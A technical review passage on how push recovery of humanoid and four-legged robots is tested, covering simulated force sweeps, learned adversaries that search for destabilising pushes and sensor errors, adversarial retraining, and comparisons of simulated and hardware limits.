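The public scopes of the ISO and ASTM projects don't mention software updates. A strict rule would tie each certificate to one version of the network and require the whole test to be repeated after any change. With 29 pushes in each of eight directions, each update would require at least 232 pushes, which a company that releases software every month would probably resist.

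A shorter retest would cost less but would reliably catch only large drops in performance. Suppose a robot used to survive 95% of pushes, and the laboratory repeats ten of them after each update and withdraws the certificate if the robot falls three or more times. If the update has lowered the true survival rate to 60%, the retest catches the drop 83% of the time. If the rate has dropped to 85%, so that the robot falls three times as often as before, the retest catches it only 18% of the time.

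## Pushes and mass changes swept in simulation

The 232 pushes of a full retest would take a laboratory most of a day at the pace of the DYSTURBANCE campaign, but a simulator that runs thousands of robots in parallel can finish them in under a minute. Many published figures for push recovery therefore come from simulated sweeps, which step through a fixed grid of push sizes, directions or changes to the robot.

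### A jump in velocity or a timed force

A simulator can apply a push in two ways. It can change the robot's velocity by Δv between one time step and the next, or it can apply a force F to one part of the body for a set time T. Rapier's *rigid body forces and impulses*, a manual page for a physics engine, describes both methods. They deliver the same impulse when

Δv = FT/m

A force of 100 N for 0.1 s gives the 35 kg example robot an impulse of 10 N·s, which corresponds to a velocity change of 0.29 m/s. A velocity change of 0.5 m/s corresponds to 17.5 N·s, or 175 N for 0.1 s. Zhao and colleagues combined the two methods when they tested *LocoWM* on a simulated humanoid with a tray. They set a velocity change of up to 0.5 m/s along each axis and delivered it as a force lasting 0.1 s.

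Two pushes with the same impulse can differ in difficulty. In the pendulum model, a force lasting 0.2 s moves the example robot's capture point only 70% as far as a sudden jump in velocity does. A force on the upper torso also tips the robot, whereas a jump in velocity only shifts it.

The jump in velocity also affects the feet. Simulators usually describe a robot by the position of its base (the pelvis or trunk) and the angles of its joints, so if the base suddenly speeds up and the joint speeds stay the same, every part of the robot speeds up with it. A foot in the air then keeps pace with the body instead of lagging behind, which should make the next step easier. The floor stops the planted foot and removes some of the added momentum, so mΔv slightly overstates the momentum the robot has to absorb.

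Weng and colleagues object to simulated forces for two reasons. The force often keeps its direction even as the robot's body turns, and the tester fixes the contact time in advance, although on hardware that time depends on the robot.

The first objection matters little for short pushes. After a hard simulated push in the *ADP* study, one policy's trunk rotated at just over 100° per second. At that rate, a force that turned with the trunk would change direction by only about 10° in 0.1 s, but by about 50° in half a second, which is too large to ignore.

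The second objection is more serious. A preset force gives every controller the same impulse, which the ram could not guarantee, but it removes the controller's influence on the contact, such as the rebound from a stiff robot. A tester can restore that influence by simulating the striking object. Ferigo, Camoriano and colleagues (2021) did this in *On the Emergence of Whole-body Strategies from Humanoid Robot Push-recovery Learning*, firing spheres at a simulated iCub humanoid to make the forces more realistic, though they used preset forces for their scored tests. With a simulated object, the contact time depends on how the simulator models a collision, which the tester would have to check against a real one.

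### Two very different limits for one humanoid

Liu and Lee and colleagues both tested a simulated G1, but their limits differ by a factor of six or more.

Liu pushed the torso of a standing robot with 50 to 300 N for 0.1 s in eight directions, using 200 episodes per force. The policy, RecoverFormer, recovered every time at 50 and 100 N. It recovered in 85% of episodes at 150 N, 79% at 200 N and 68% at both 250 and 300 N. The 80% limit on this grid is therefore 15 N·s, but it could equally be 20 N·s, because 200 episodes are too few to distinguish 79% from 80%. For comparison, the pendulum model gives the example robot a limit of 16 N·s for a 0.1 s push if it does not step.

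Lee and colleagues' ADP policy recovered from 91.4% of sudden 3 m/s changes in velocity (99 N·s). Its J80 was 115.5 N·s, equivalent to a 3.5 m/s change, which moves the capture point almost a metre away on a robot 1.27 m tall. That change is about four times the pendulum model's limit for one 40 cm step landing after 0.3 s, so the robot must take several quick steps.

The form of the push may explain some of the gap, since Lee and colleagues' jump doesn't tip the robot or leave its feet behind. Training probably explains more. Liu's training pushes were 50 to 200 N but lasted only one control step of 0.02 s, so they delivered 1 to 4 N·s, less than the weakest test push of 5 N·s. The hanging-weight tests exposed a similar problem in Digit's first learned controllers. Lee and colleagues trained their policies with a schedule of pushes but do not give its range.

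ADP is also sensitive to the number of time steps used in one part of its training. A second network compares the robot's momentum, contact forces and foot contacts with those of an idealised robot over eight time steps at once, and rewards the policy when the two are similar. With four steps, the success rate at 99 N·s dropped to 49.2%, and with sixteen it dropped to 33.6%. Lee and colleagues chose the number of steps using the same test that provides their headline score, so that score is probably a little optimistic. Their hardware demonstration was only qualitative, so it provides no measurement of either limit on a real G1.

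### Changing the mass, the floor and the room

A tester can make a simulated robot heavier by changing one number, but this differs from strapping on a sandbag. Scaling the torso's mass leaves the torso's centre of mass in place, whereas adding a backpack would move it. Simulators can also change inertia without changing mass, which helps testers find the cause of a failure but is hard to reproduce on hardware.

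Liu tested RecoverFormer with 150 N pushes under several such changes, none of which it had met in training:

| Condition | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Standard | 93.5% |
| Slippery floor (friction coefficient 0.3) | 91.5% |
| 30 ms delay | 89.0% |
| 25% more upper-body mass | 75.5% |
| All three changes together | 99.0% |

Added mass on its own reduced performance by far the most, yet the robot did best when the same mass was combined with a slippery floor and a delay. Chance can't explain a difference that large in 200 episodes. Liu suggests that several changes at once give the network more evidence about its situation, but an unnoticed difference in the set-up seems at least as likely. Testing the changes two at a time would help find the cause.

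The results in a room with walls are also puzzling. The robot recovered in every trial there, at forces up to 300 N, although it had trained only on open floor. At 150 N it recovered every time even with the wall 1.40 m away, which is further than the robot is tall. Liu credits a part of the network that learned from a reward for hand contact which surfaces are useful. But Liu also says that this reward is active only in rooms with walls or clutter, so a policy trained on open floor would never have received it. A nearby wall can also prop up a robot that has no skill at using it. These figures are therefore weak evidence that the robot has learned to brace itself.

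### Beyond the pushes met in training

Some sweeps deliberately go past the training range, which can reverse the ranking of controllers. Spoljaric and colleagues trained four-legged robots with pushes of 50 to 150 N and tested them with 0.1 s pushes of 50 to 300 N. Some of their networks chose joint stiffness as well as target angles. One set a separate stiffness for each of the 12 joints, and another set one shared value for the hips, one for the thighs and one for the knees.

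| Stiffness setting | Success below 150 N | Success below 300 N | Estimated success from 150 to 300 N |
|---|---|---|---|
| One value per joint type | 100% | 81.6% | 69% |
| One value per leg | 99.7% | 85.7% | 76% |
| One value per joint | 98.7% | 90.4% | 85% |

The last column assumes that the forces were spread evenly. Of the six controllers, the one with a value per joint type did best inside the training range and worst over the full range, and the one with a value per joint did the opposite. The gap between them is barely more than one percentage point inside the range, which could be luck, but about 15 points outside it. Testing only up to 150 N would have favored the controller that fell most often under harder pushes.

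The controller that performed best under hard pushes followed speed commands least accurately. Spoljaric and colleagues preferred the controller with a value for each leg, which did well at both. They tested the real robot with a 5 kg load and on rough ground, but not with pushes.

The earlier iCub study also tested pushes much stronger than those used in training, which were always 200 N for 0.2 s. Ferigo and colleagues swept forces from 50 to 700 N in steps of 25 N, in 12 directions, with five repeats of each, for a total of 1,620 pushes. The robot withstood up to 300 N (60 N·s) in every direction and up to 400 N (80 N·s) in some. It also withstood the forces in its training range on a floor more slippery than any it had trained on.

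### Direction, height and place

A sweep is often most useful for mapping where the robot is weak. Zhao and colleagues pushed a simulated Go2-W, a wheeled robot, as it drove forwards at 0.5 m/s with a load on its back. For each push direction, they mapped the force at which the load stayed on in half of the trials. This force was highest for LocoWM in nearly every direction.

All the controllers kept the load on more easily under sideways pushes than under pushes from the front or back. Spoljaric and colleagues found the opposite for their robot, which withstood more force along its line of walking. The two maps measure different things, since a robot can stay up while its load slides off. Wheels may also contribute to the difference, because they roll forwards and backwards but not sideways. Zhao and colleagues do not state how long these pushes lasted, so the forces on their map can't be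 converted to newton-seconds.

In *Safe Learning of Locomotion Skills from MPC*, Pua and Khadiv (2024) measured a separate 80% limit in each of eight directions for the small four-legged robot Solo12, rather than averaging over directions as J80 does. Testing only four directions would miss the problem in a robot that falls mainly under diagonal pushes.

Recovery also depends on where the robot is pushed. Ferigo and colleagues pushed the iCub in random directions with 200 N for 0.2 s, about every 3 s. It withstood an average of 17 pushes in a row on the base, 10 on the elbow and 5 on the chest. Each episode had about 20 pushes, so if the outcomes were independent, the robot survived roughly 98% of single pushes on the base and 84% on the chest. A sweep that pushed only the base would have missed most of these falls.

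Poddar, McCrory and colleagues (2026) also varied the height of the push in *Embedding Classical Balance Control Principles in Reinforcement Learning for Humanoid Recovery*. Their simulated Unitree H1-2 humanoid recovered most often from the lowest pushes and least often from the highest.

The robot's response changed with the size of the push. It used its ankles at 50 to 100 N, its hips at 100 to 200 N and a step at 200 to 300 N. At 300 N and above, it braced itself with its hands before standing up again. The researchers had rewarded it for keeping its capture point over its feet, but had not scripted this sequence.

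They then moved the policy to a second simulator, MuJoCo, and applied forces of up to 500 N in four directions from five starting positions. From standing or squatting, the robot recovered in more than half of the trials at 200 N. From sitting or lying on its back, it recovered in fewer than a quarter once the force exceeded 100 N. A trial counted as a success if the robot ended up high enough, still enough and within 72° of vertical for at least a second. A trial in which the robot fell flat and got up again could therefore count as a success, though most other studies would count it as a failure.

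### The results side by side

The table includes one hardware result for contrast. *Booster Lab* (2026) describes a learned controller that kept a real humanoid upright when a 10 kg ball, released from a height of 1.3 m, struck it. The paper estimates the impulse at up to about 50 N·s, which matches a ball that falls the full 1.3 m and stops on impact. If the ball struck the robot 70 cm above the floor, it would have fallen only 60 cm and delivered about 34 N·s, or more if it rebounded.

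| Source | Robot and mass | Push | Result | Success means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | G1, 33 kg | Instant jump in velocity | 91% at 99 N·s; J80 of 115.5 N·s | No fall |
| Liu | G1, 35 kg | 0.1 s, torso | 100% at 10 N·s, 79% at 20, 68% at 30 | Tilt within 45°, standing within 10 s |
| *Hold Before You Step* (not learned) | G1, mass not stated | 0.2 s, torso | 81% over 10–16 N·s | Standing at the end, only the feet touch the floor |
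| Zhao and colleagues | G1, mass not stated | 0.1 s, three per trial | 83% at up to about 17 N·s along each axis | Object stays upright on the tray |
| Ferigo and colleagues | iCub, 33 kg | 0.2 s, base | Up to 60 N·s in all directions, 80 in some | Still standing after 7 s |
| Spoljaric and colleagues | Four-legged, mass not stated | 0.1 s, trunk | 82–90% over 5–30 N·s | Still walking at the end |
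| Poddar and colleagues | H1-2, mass not stated | Duration not stated | Over 50% at 200 N (20–40 N·s if as long as in training) | Standing at the end, even after a fall |
| *Booster Lab* (real robot) | Humanoid, mass not stated | Blow from a ball | Recovered at up to about 50 N·s | No fall |

The second and third rows are the closest match, since both concern a G1 in MuJoCo with pushes to the torso. After correction for duration, Liu's policy recovered every time at about 8 N·s and 85% of the time at about 12 N·s. The controller in *Hold Before You Step* recovered in 81% of runs at about 7 to 11 N·s. Liu's learned policy looks slightly better, but the other controller was tested with sensor noise and a 10 ms delay, which could account for the difference.

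The first row uses the same robot as these two but can't be compared with them because the push acts differently. The iCub has about the same mass as the G1 but a different build, and the remaining rows differ in their success criteria or lack a mass or duration. Comparisons between controllers within the same study are much more reliable.

Even if all papers used the same push, they would still score the results differently. *P-BFM* (2026) tests a humanoid following recorded motions over uneven ground, with a push of 50 to 200 N at the pelvis for 0.2 s. Success means returning to the intended heading and speed within 3 or 5 s. *P-BFM* warns against reading the result as a general rate of recovery from falls.

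### Many trials of one model

A thorough sweep might cover 12 directions, 10 push sizes, 8 moments in the stride and 3 heights, with 100 trials of each combination. That comes to 288,000 pushes. A simulator running 4,096 robots at once, with 10 s per trial, would need about 12 minutes even if it ran no faster than real time. A laboratory doing one push a minute would need 200 days of continuous testing.

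Repeating a push in a simulator without random variation gives the same outcome every time, so a repeat adds information only if something else changes. In *Hold Before You Step*, runs with the same random seed shared their sensor noise, and each combination of conditions had only four or six seeds. The number of independent runs can therefore be much smaller than the total.

More trials don't correct a mistake in the simulator either; they only measure the wrong success rate more precisely. Ferigo and colleagues did not limit the motors' torque in simulation, and they saw occasional high torque spikes. A real motor could not have supplied these, so some of the iCub's recoveries might have been impossible on the real robot. Poddar and colleagues avoided this error by lowering the torque limits to their real values before training ended. They had started at ten times those values, which helped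 the robot discover how to stand up.

The choice of grid can hide failures too. Without a push, the H1-2 policy stood up from all five set positions in MuJoCo. In its training simulator, it succeeded in 93.4% of 10,000 trials from random positions, and most failures occurred when its limbs got stuck in an awkward arrangement. The simulators differ, but a likely reason for the gap is that the five set positions didn't include the awkward ones. A finer grid would help, but each new variable multiplies its size, and weaknesses can still lie between grid points. An adversarial search looks for such weaknesses directly.

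## Learned adversaries in simulation

A learned adversary is a second neural network that chooses each push based on the robot's current state, whereas a simulated sweep applies pushes that a tester chose beforehand. Reinforcement learning trains the adversary much as it trains a controller, except that the adversary earns reward when the robot does badly. The tester sets limits, such as a maximum force, because a strong enough push will topple any robot.

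### A game between two networks

Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) set out this method for simulated robots in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*. They started from the idea that an error in a simulator acts like an extra force. Unexpectedly high friction, for example, amounts to a force against the motion. An unknown mass Δm fixed to the body amounts to the force

F = Δm(g − a)

where g is gravity, pointing down, and a is the acceleration of the body at that point. A controller that withstands every force up to some size should therefore also tolerate a range of wrong masses and frictions, even if nobody listed them in advance.

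The training is a game between the controller μ and the adversary ν:

max_μ min_ν E[ Σ r(s_t, a_t, f_t) ]

Here s_t is the state at step t, a_t is the controller's action, f_t is the adversary's force and r is the controller's reward. The controller learns to maximize the expected total reward, and the adversary learns to minimize it. The two networks take turns learning, with one held fixed while the other trains. If the adversary never changed, the controller could learn to counter just that one pattern of pushes.

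Pinto and colleagues tried this on five simple simulated robots, including a one-legged hopper and a two-legged walker that moved in a plane. They trained 50 controllers for each task from different random starts. With no adversary present, the best adversarially trained walker scored 5,854 points, compared with 5,418 for the best ordinary one. The hopper's scores were almost equal. They then changed the torso's mass and the floor's friction, which had stayed fixed in training, and the adversarially trained controllers generally kept more of their reward. The walker's adversary had pushed only its feet, so the better results with a heavier torso support the idea that training against forces also helps with other errors.

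Pinto and colleagues warn that very large forces make training unstable. Their adversary never acted on a real robot, unlike the grasping adversary that some of them had built earlier.

### Rewarding the adversary for a fall

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, used learned adversaries mainly to find faults in finished controllers. Their robot was ANYmal, and their adversary maximises

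E[ Σ γ^t (−alive_t + r_aux) ] − λL

The term alive_t equals 1 as long as the robot has not failed, so every moment upright costs the adversary a point. The factor γ is slightly below 1 and makes later moments count less. The auxiliary reward is

r_aux = c₁·g_z + c₂·(ω_x² + ω_y²) + c₃·Σ max(0, |τ_j|/τ_lim,j − 1)

The first part of the adversary's reward is for tipping the robot, since g_z is −1 when the robot is upright and rises as it tips. The second is for shaking the body, and the third is for driving joint torques τ_j beyond their limits. These parts guide the adversary early in training, before it has caused any falls.

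The last term, λL, is a smoothness penalty. L is an upper bound on how sharply the adversary's output can change when its input changes slightly. It is the product of one number per layer of the adversary's network, each measuring the size of that layer's weights. Without the penalty, the adversary's output jumped between its extreme values, which real disturbances and sensor errors seldom do.

It would seem simpler to reverse the controller's own reward, as Pinto and colleagues did. Shi and colleagues tried this and several other changes:

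| Adversary's reward | Training rounds until it settled | Did the robot fall? |
|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 240 | Yes |
| Controller's reward, reversed | 320 | No |
| No cost for each moment upright | 280 | No |
| No reward for bad orientation or shaking | 650 | Yes |
| No reward for excess torque | 720 | Yes |

The reversed reward failed because much of a walking controller's reward concerns speed, foot clearance and effort. A fall ends the attempt and gives a reward of zero, which can be better for the controller than walking badly. If the controller loses half a point for each step of bad walking, an adversary with the reversed reward gains 250 points when the robot walks badly for 500 steps, but only 25 when it falls after 50. The adversary therefore learns to keep the robot upright and walking badly. Reversal probably worked better for the hopper and walker because those tasks give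 the controller a bonus for each moment it stays upright.

### Pushes that standard tests miss

Shi and colleagues first attacked a simple controller that senses only the robot's own body. The simulated ANYmal walked on flat ground at 0.4 m/s, and the adversary could push its body with up to 100 N, roughly a quarter of the robot's weight, along each horizontal axis. At first, the adversary could push sideways in only one direction.

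For comparison, the robot also faced four standard tests within the same limits: a constant push, a new random push every two seconds, a maximum-force push in a new random direction every two seconds, and an impact lasting 0.2 s. None of these caused a fall in 1,000 trials, while the adversary made the robot fall every time.

The two results are compatible. A run of 1,000 random trials without a fall allows a failure rate of about 0.3%, and the sequences that topple the robot may be much rarer than that. The adversary could also change its push at every control step, which the standard tests did not do. But random pushes that changed that often would mostly cancel out. At 50 changes a second, 100 N pushes deliver 100 N·s in one second if they all point the same way, but typically only about 14 N·s if each points left or right at random.

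The pendulum model gives one reason why timing matters. To hold its capture point still against a force F, a standing robot has to shift its centre of pressure by F/(mω²). If the 35 kg example robot could do this instantly, it could resist any force up to mω²d, or 49 N, however the force varied. Now suppose its centre of pressure responds after a delay δ of 50 ms. For a steady push that starts when the robot is at rest, the limit drops to

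F = mω²d·e^(−ωδ)

which is 41 N. If the push suddenly reverses while the robot is braced against it, the centre of pressure stays on the wrong side for 50 ms, and the limit becomes

F = mω²d / (2e^(ωδ) − 1)

or 35 N, assuming equal margins at the toe and heel. A test with steady pushes of 38 N would record no falls or steps, but an adversary with the same maximum force could unbalance the robot by reversing the push at the right moment.

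Shi and colleagues also held a contest to see whether people could find such attacks. They invited 100 volunteers with a background in robotics to topple the simulated robot, and only three succeeded. Each volunteer had five minutes after learning the controls. They could use joysticks to push the body with up to 100 N along each axis and to override the robot's sideways and turning commands.

The winners' successful attacks took an average of 4.0, 5.8 and 11.5 s to make the robot fall. The adversary's took 1.38 s on average, and the robot rolled over faster as it fell. To make the contest fairer, the researchers did not give the adversary the joint readings and let it change its push only five times a second, so an average attack involved only about seven choices of push.

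The adversary still had a large advantage, because it had been trained on many more simulated attempts than anyone could make in five minutes. The contest suggests that a short session of improvised pushing, which is how many laboratories test real robots, is unlikely to find a controller's worst weakness. It doesn't show how well an expert would do after a week of practice.

### The smallest attack that works

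Domain randomisation is the usual defence against unexpected pushes, so Shi and colleagues trained another controller with random forces of up to 100 N that changed five times a second. It withstood stronger attacks than a controller trained without random forces. An adversary with the same 100 N limit still made it fall, so the random pushes in training did not cover the sequences that an adversary can find.

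To compare controllers, the researchers looked for the smallest force limit at which the adversary could still cause a fall. They gave the adversary its current force limit as an input and varied the limit during training, so one network learned to attack at many strengths. They lowered the limit until the robot stayed up, and repeated this on several types of terrain. The controller trained with random pushes scored better than the one trained without them, and a version retrained against an adversary scored best.

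This score improves on a plain success rate because it measures how strong a disturbance must be to become dangerous. However, it limits only the force at each moment, not how long the adversary can push, so it isn't a recoverable impulse, and a score of 60 N can't be compared with a 60 N shove lasting 0.1 s.

The score's main weakness is that it depends on the adversary's skill. If one adversary needs 60 N to topple the robot, a better one might need only 40 N, so the measured value is an upper bound on the smallest force that can topple it. The score can also rank two controllers in the wrong order if the adversary for one of them trained badly. Training several adversaries from different random starts and reporting the lowest force limit at which any of them succeeds would reduce this risk but not remove it. An adversary trained to attack at every strength may also do worse at a given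 limit than one trained for that limit alone.

Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their method is not guaranteed to find every weakness. Each adversary tends to settle on one kind of attack. They changed the weights in the reward to train other adversaries, which made the body hit a front leg or pushed a knee motor beyond its torque limit. Shi and colleagues also toppled a simulated Unitree A1 that used a model-based controller, so this kind of vulnerability is not limited to neural networks.

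### Attacking several weak points at once

The second target was the controller that had taken ANYmal on the mountain hike without a fall. Shi and colleagues kept each channel of attack within limits that the robot might meet in use:

| Channel | Limit |
|---|---|
| Speed command | 0.5 m/s forwards, backwards or sideways; 0.5 rad/s turning |
| False orientation reading | 3° in roll, pitch and yaw |
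| Force on the feet | 15 N |

Each value could change by at most a tenth of its maximum every 0.02 s, so a force needed at least 0.2 s to rise from zero to 15 N. The orientation limit came from measurements of the real robot, whose orientation estimates were sometimes wrong by almost 3°, even on flat indoor ground.

Any two of the three channels together were enough to make the robot fall, as were all three, but no single channel was. A false reading can make the robot more vulnerable to another disturbance. If a controller responds to a false tilt of 3° by leaning 3° the other way, gravity pulls a 44 kg robot sideways about as strongly as a 23 N push would. That alone may be harmless, but it leaves the robot less able to withstand a sudden turn or a force on a foot.

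A robot that passes a push test and a sensor-error test separately may still fail when both disturbances occur together. The failed single-channel attacks don't prove the robot is safe either, because they show only that these adversaries found no failure within these limits.

An adversary can also use the terrain. Near stairs, one with access to the controller's terrain readings first turned the robot towards the edge and then made it fall there. On flat ground, it attacked straight away. A sweep with a fixed walking direction would not include the turn towards the edge.

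### Retraining against the adversary

Shi and colleagues also used the attacks to improve the controllers. They continued training the existing network with the same reward, but replaced some of the random disturbances with the adversary's attacks. The hiking controller had only a 5% chance of encountering the adversary. The researchers warn that too many attacks can make a controller overcautious.

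One round of retraining may fix only the weakness that the adversary exploited. In the simple case, the first adversary could push to only one side. After the researchers retrained the controller, a new adversary that could push to either side toppled the robot again, mostly by pushing to the side that the first one couldn't. In a related experiment, they started with a controller whose training had included only pushes roughly along the robot's line of travel. Improving its resistance on both sides took two rounds, each with a different adversary.

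Retraining worked better for the hiking controller. A new adversary could not make the robot fall, even when the researchers raised the limit on orientation error from 3° to 5°. They also attacked the real robot, where the adversary could falsify readings and commands but not apply forces.

Performance in ordinary walking changed little. Across four types of terrain, the average speed error changed by between −0.006 and +0.008 m/s. Average joint torque rose by at most 0.42 N·m, and on rough ground it fell by 1.76 N·m. Any overcautious behaviour was therefore too slight to appear in these averages, which don't show the controller's worst moments.

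Controllers that train against an adversary from the beginning can run into more trouble. In simulations of four-legged robots, Long and colleagues tried plain adversarial training with forces of up to 100 N. The resulting controller failed almost at once on every terrain, even under random forces. Their remedy was to charge the adversary for the force it used. It maximises

C − η·‖f‖

where C is the controller's loss of performance, ‖f‖ is the size of the force and η sets the price. The controller has to keep C below η‖f‖ on average, with some allowance for whether the robot is moving into a better or worse position. A strong push may therefore cause a large error, but a weak push may not.

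They then froze this controller and three others, and trained a new adversary from scratch against each. Three of the controllers failed at the first attack, while the one trained with the force penalty withstood many. This is a good design because an existing adversary might be effective against one controller and harmless to another. However, the winning controller had an advantage because it had trained against an adversary with the same kind of reward as the one in the test.

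It also followed commands more accurately under a disturbance it had not trained on, a 150 N push lasting 0.5 s (an impulse of 75 N·s).

### Adversarial forces in 2025 and 2026

An adversary trained against one controller learns to exploit that controller's actions, and it may choose poor pushes when the actions change. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* when they built a safety filter, a program that corrects a controller's actions when they would be dangerous. They therefore trained the adversary on actions from many controllers, saved at different stages of several training runs.

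Their filter relies on a network Q(x, u, f), which estimates the smallest safety margin the robot will have from now on if it is in state x, takes action u and meets force f. The best margin that the robot can secure is

V(x) = max_u min_f Q(x, u, f)

At each step, the filter picks the action closest to the controller's choice that preserves enough of this margin against the worst force. It cannot search all the forces in time, so it treats the force chosen by the adversary as the worst one.

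In simulation, the adversary could push the torso of a four-legged Unitree Go2 at any point and in any direction with up to 50 N, about a third of the robot's weight. A trial counted as unsafe if a corner of the torso came within 10 cm of the ground. The robot stayed safe in 16% of trials without a filter and in 38% with an older type of filter that intervenes only at the last moment. With the new filter, it stayed safe in all 50 trials.

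The new filter's true failure rate could still be almost 6%, by the formula for runs without a failure. More importantly, the adversary in the test was the same network that the filter used to predict the worst force, so the filter could forecast each attack almost perfectly. A new adversary trained against the finished filter would be a harder test.

Oh and colleagues ran that kind of check on an inverted pendulum, which is simple enough for a computer to calculate the worst force for each filter on a fine grid. The new filter kept the pendulum safe in all 20 trials, and its estimate of the safe region nearly matched the exact one. The Go2 simulation has 36 state variables, compared with the pendulum's two, which is too many for an exact calculation.

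Other recent papers use "adversarial" in other senses. *SafeMind* (2026) lists a 50 N push among its adversarial disturbances and reports no failures in 200 trials, with an average recovery time of 1.25 s. But no opponent chose those pushes, so the result isn't comparable with Oh and colleagues' trials at the same maximum force. In Lee and colleagues' ADP, the adversarial network only scores the robot's motion during training and applies no forces.

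Maslennikov, Zaliaev and colleagues (2025), in *Robust RL Control for Bipedal Locomotion with Closed Kinematic Chains*, used an adversary to retrain a controller for TopA, a 20 kg biped. The adversary pushed the robot's feet, falsified its gravity reading and altered its speed commands. After 1,000 rounds of ordinary training, the adversary and the controller took turns training for 200 rounds each, five times over.

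They then tested the controller in simulation with constant forces on the torso, from −30 to 30 N along each axis, for up to 10 s. Adversarial training raised the average time before a fall from 8.48 to 9.71 s. They reported this as a 14% improvement, which understates the effect because no trial could last longer than 10 s. The average time by which trials fell short of that limit dropped by about 80%, from 1.52 to 0.29 s. But the alternating rounds also doubled the controller's training time, so part of the gain may have come from the extra training if the comparison controller stopped after 1,000 rounds.

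Adversarial retraining did have a drawback here, raising average motor torque by 5 to 12% in the five walking and turning tasks that both controllers completed. Speed tracking improved in four of the five and got slightly worse when the robot walked backwards.

*HAFO* (2025) describes a controller for the Unitree G1 humanoid trained with adversarial upper-body movements and gradually increasing outside forces. In simulated tests with constant forces and one-second pushes in eight directions, the controller withstood stronger forces in most directions than a version trained without the outside forces. Although the training was adversarial, the tests used fixed directions and steadily rising forces, so they could miss the kind of sequence that toppled ANYmal.

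The strongest numbers for the G1 come from an adversary that doesn't push at all. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots*, let theirs alter the sensor readings, the controller's actions and the strength of the motors. They compared it with random changes within the same limits:

| Controller's training | Success under random changes | Success under learned attack |
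|---|---|---|
| No disturbances | 77.3% | 0% |
| Domain randomisation | 94.4% | 0% |
| Learned adversary | 97.4% | 95.7% |

Testing with only random changes would show a gap of three percentage points between the last two controllers, although the difference under attack was almost total. The 95.7% would be less impressive if it came from the same adversary that the controller had trained against. The adversarially trained G1 also did better on real terrain. Over 20 attempts on each of five surfaces, including stairs and gravel, it succeeded 90 times out of 100, compared with 64 for the G1 trained with domain randomisation. These trials tested walking on difficult ground and did not measure resistance to pushes.

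Several other adversaries work through the robot's sensors. *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) attacks simulated ANYmal and Aliengo robots by altering the state their controllers receive. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning in Robotics via Adaptive Gradient-Masked Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compares a similar adversary with random noise and older attack methods, all with the same limit on the size of the change. The shared limit makes the comparison fair, but it can't be converted to newtons.

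What the controller learns depends partly on how often the adversary attacks. Zhang and colleagues penalised their adversary for every step on which it acted, and it learned to leave the robot alone on flat ground and attack just as the robot began to climb stairs. Raising the penalty improved the controller up to a point, but when the penalty was too high, the adversary attacked too rarely for the controller to learn much. When the adversary attacked all the time, the controller became so cautious that, without any disturbance, it did worse than one trained with domain randomisation.

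*Adversarial Fine-tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control* (2025) reports a similar loss in simulated tasks. Continued training under disturbances weakened the behaviour the controllers had learned for normal conditions, because they trained too little without them. The paper recommends adjusting the amount of disturbance as training progresses. It also scores each controller with no disturbance, with random disturbances and with an adversary, so readers can see whether a gain in one condition comes with a loss in another.

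## Where simulated attacks and hardware tests agree and differ

A simulated attack may exploit a flaw in the simulator instead of a weakness in the controller. Running the same attack on the robot is the obvious way to check. Shi and colleagues did this with the controller ANYmal used on the mountain hike, and their test is the most direct comparison of simulation and hardware so far.

### False readings on a real ANYmal

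The adversary could falsify the robot's orientation readings and override its speed commands, but it could not push the robot. The robot lost its balance both in simulation and on hardware when orientation errors could reach 3°, but stayed up in both when they were limited to 2°. The researchers stopped the hardware attack just before the robot fell, to avoid damage.

The agreement is encouraging but coarse, because true limits of 2.1° in simulation and 2.9° on the robot would give the same results. Shi and colleagues also don't report how many times they ran the attack on hardware.

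False readings are the easiest kind of attack to transfer to hardware, because software can add exactly the same error to a simulated reading and a real one, so only the robot's response can differ. The result therefore suggests that the simulator models this ANYmal fairly well when it is close to falling, where simulators are least trustworthy. It doesn't show that a simulated force attack would work on hardware. Shi and colleagues left forces out of the hardware tests because they could not reproduce them accurately on the robot. In their most striking result, an adversary always succeeded where 1,000 random trials caused no fall. That attack involved forces on a simpler controller, which they attacked only in simulation.

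The retrained hiking controller withstood a new adversary on the robot as well as in simulation, at every orientation limit up to 5°, even though an operator was also pushing the real robot. On a wet whiteboard and a soft mattress, the robot quickly lost its balance with the original controller but reacted better with the retrained one. Outdoors, the robot crossed rough slopes, slippery ditches, sand and steep mountain roads with the retrained controller.

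They measured only one disturbance in these trials, the false orientation reading, and give no push forces, numbers of attempts or success rates. The whiteboard and mattress trials do compare both controllers on the same surfaces. The outdoor trials show that retraining did not harm ordinary walking but can't show an improvement, because the original controller had already finished its mountain hike without falling.

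### Limits measured in simulation and on the robot

Very few studies report the same controller's push limit both in simulation and on hardware. Most papers measure the limit in simulation and then demonstrate something else on the robot. *HAFO* describes raising the force on a simulated G1 until it became unstable, but its hardware section covers tasks involving contact forces. *Reactive Humanoid Multi-Contact Using Learned Stability Models* gives impulse limits for standing, walking sideways and walking backwards, all from simulation.

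Those limits come from a binary search, which halves the range of possible impulses after each trial. The method is quick, but it is reliable only if a robot survives every push below its limit and falls after every push above it. A robot sometimes falls after one push but survives a harder one, so the search can settle on the wrong value.

Safety is one reason for the lack of paired limits. *Sequential Recovery Updates for Learned Controllers under Successful-Trajectory Preservation* (2026) describes a search for pushes near the limit of what a simulated G1 could withstand while dancing. The selected pushes had impulses of 79 and 91 N·s, about three times the momentum of the hardest blow Digit survived from the ram. Each lasted 0.1 s, so the forces were about 790 and 910 N. The paper warns that these are simulation conditions, not a guide for pushing a real robot by hand.

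Loads are safer to test, and *LOAD*, a beam-walking study by Ren, Zhu and Xiong (2026), comes closest to giving a limit for both simulation and hardware. It compared the full controller with a version that lacks an explicit estimate of the robot's mass and inertia. On a simulated 10 cm beam with an 8 kg load on one side, the full controller succeeded in about 90% of trials and the simpler version in 70%. On a real 10 cm beam, the largest load carried was 6 kg with the full controller and 0 kg with the simpler version. The full controller did better in both settings, but the simulation greatly overestimated how well the simpler version could carry a load.

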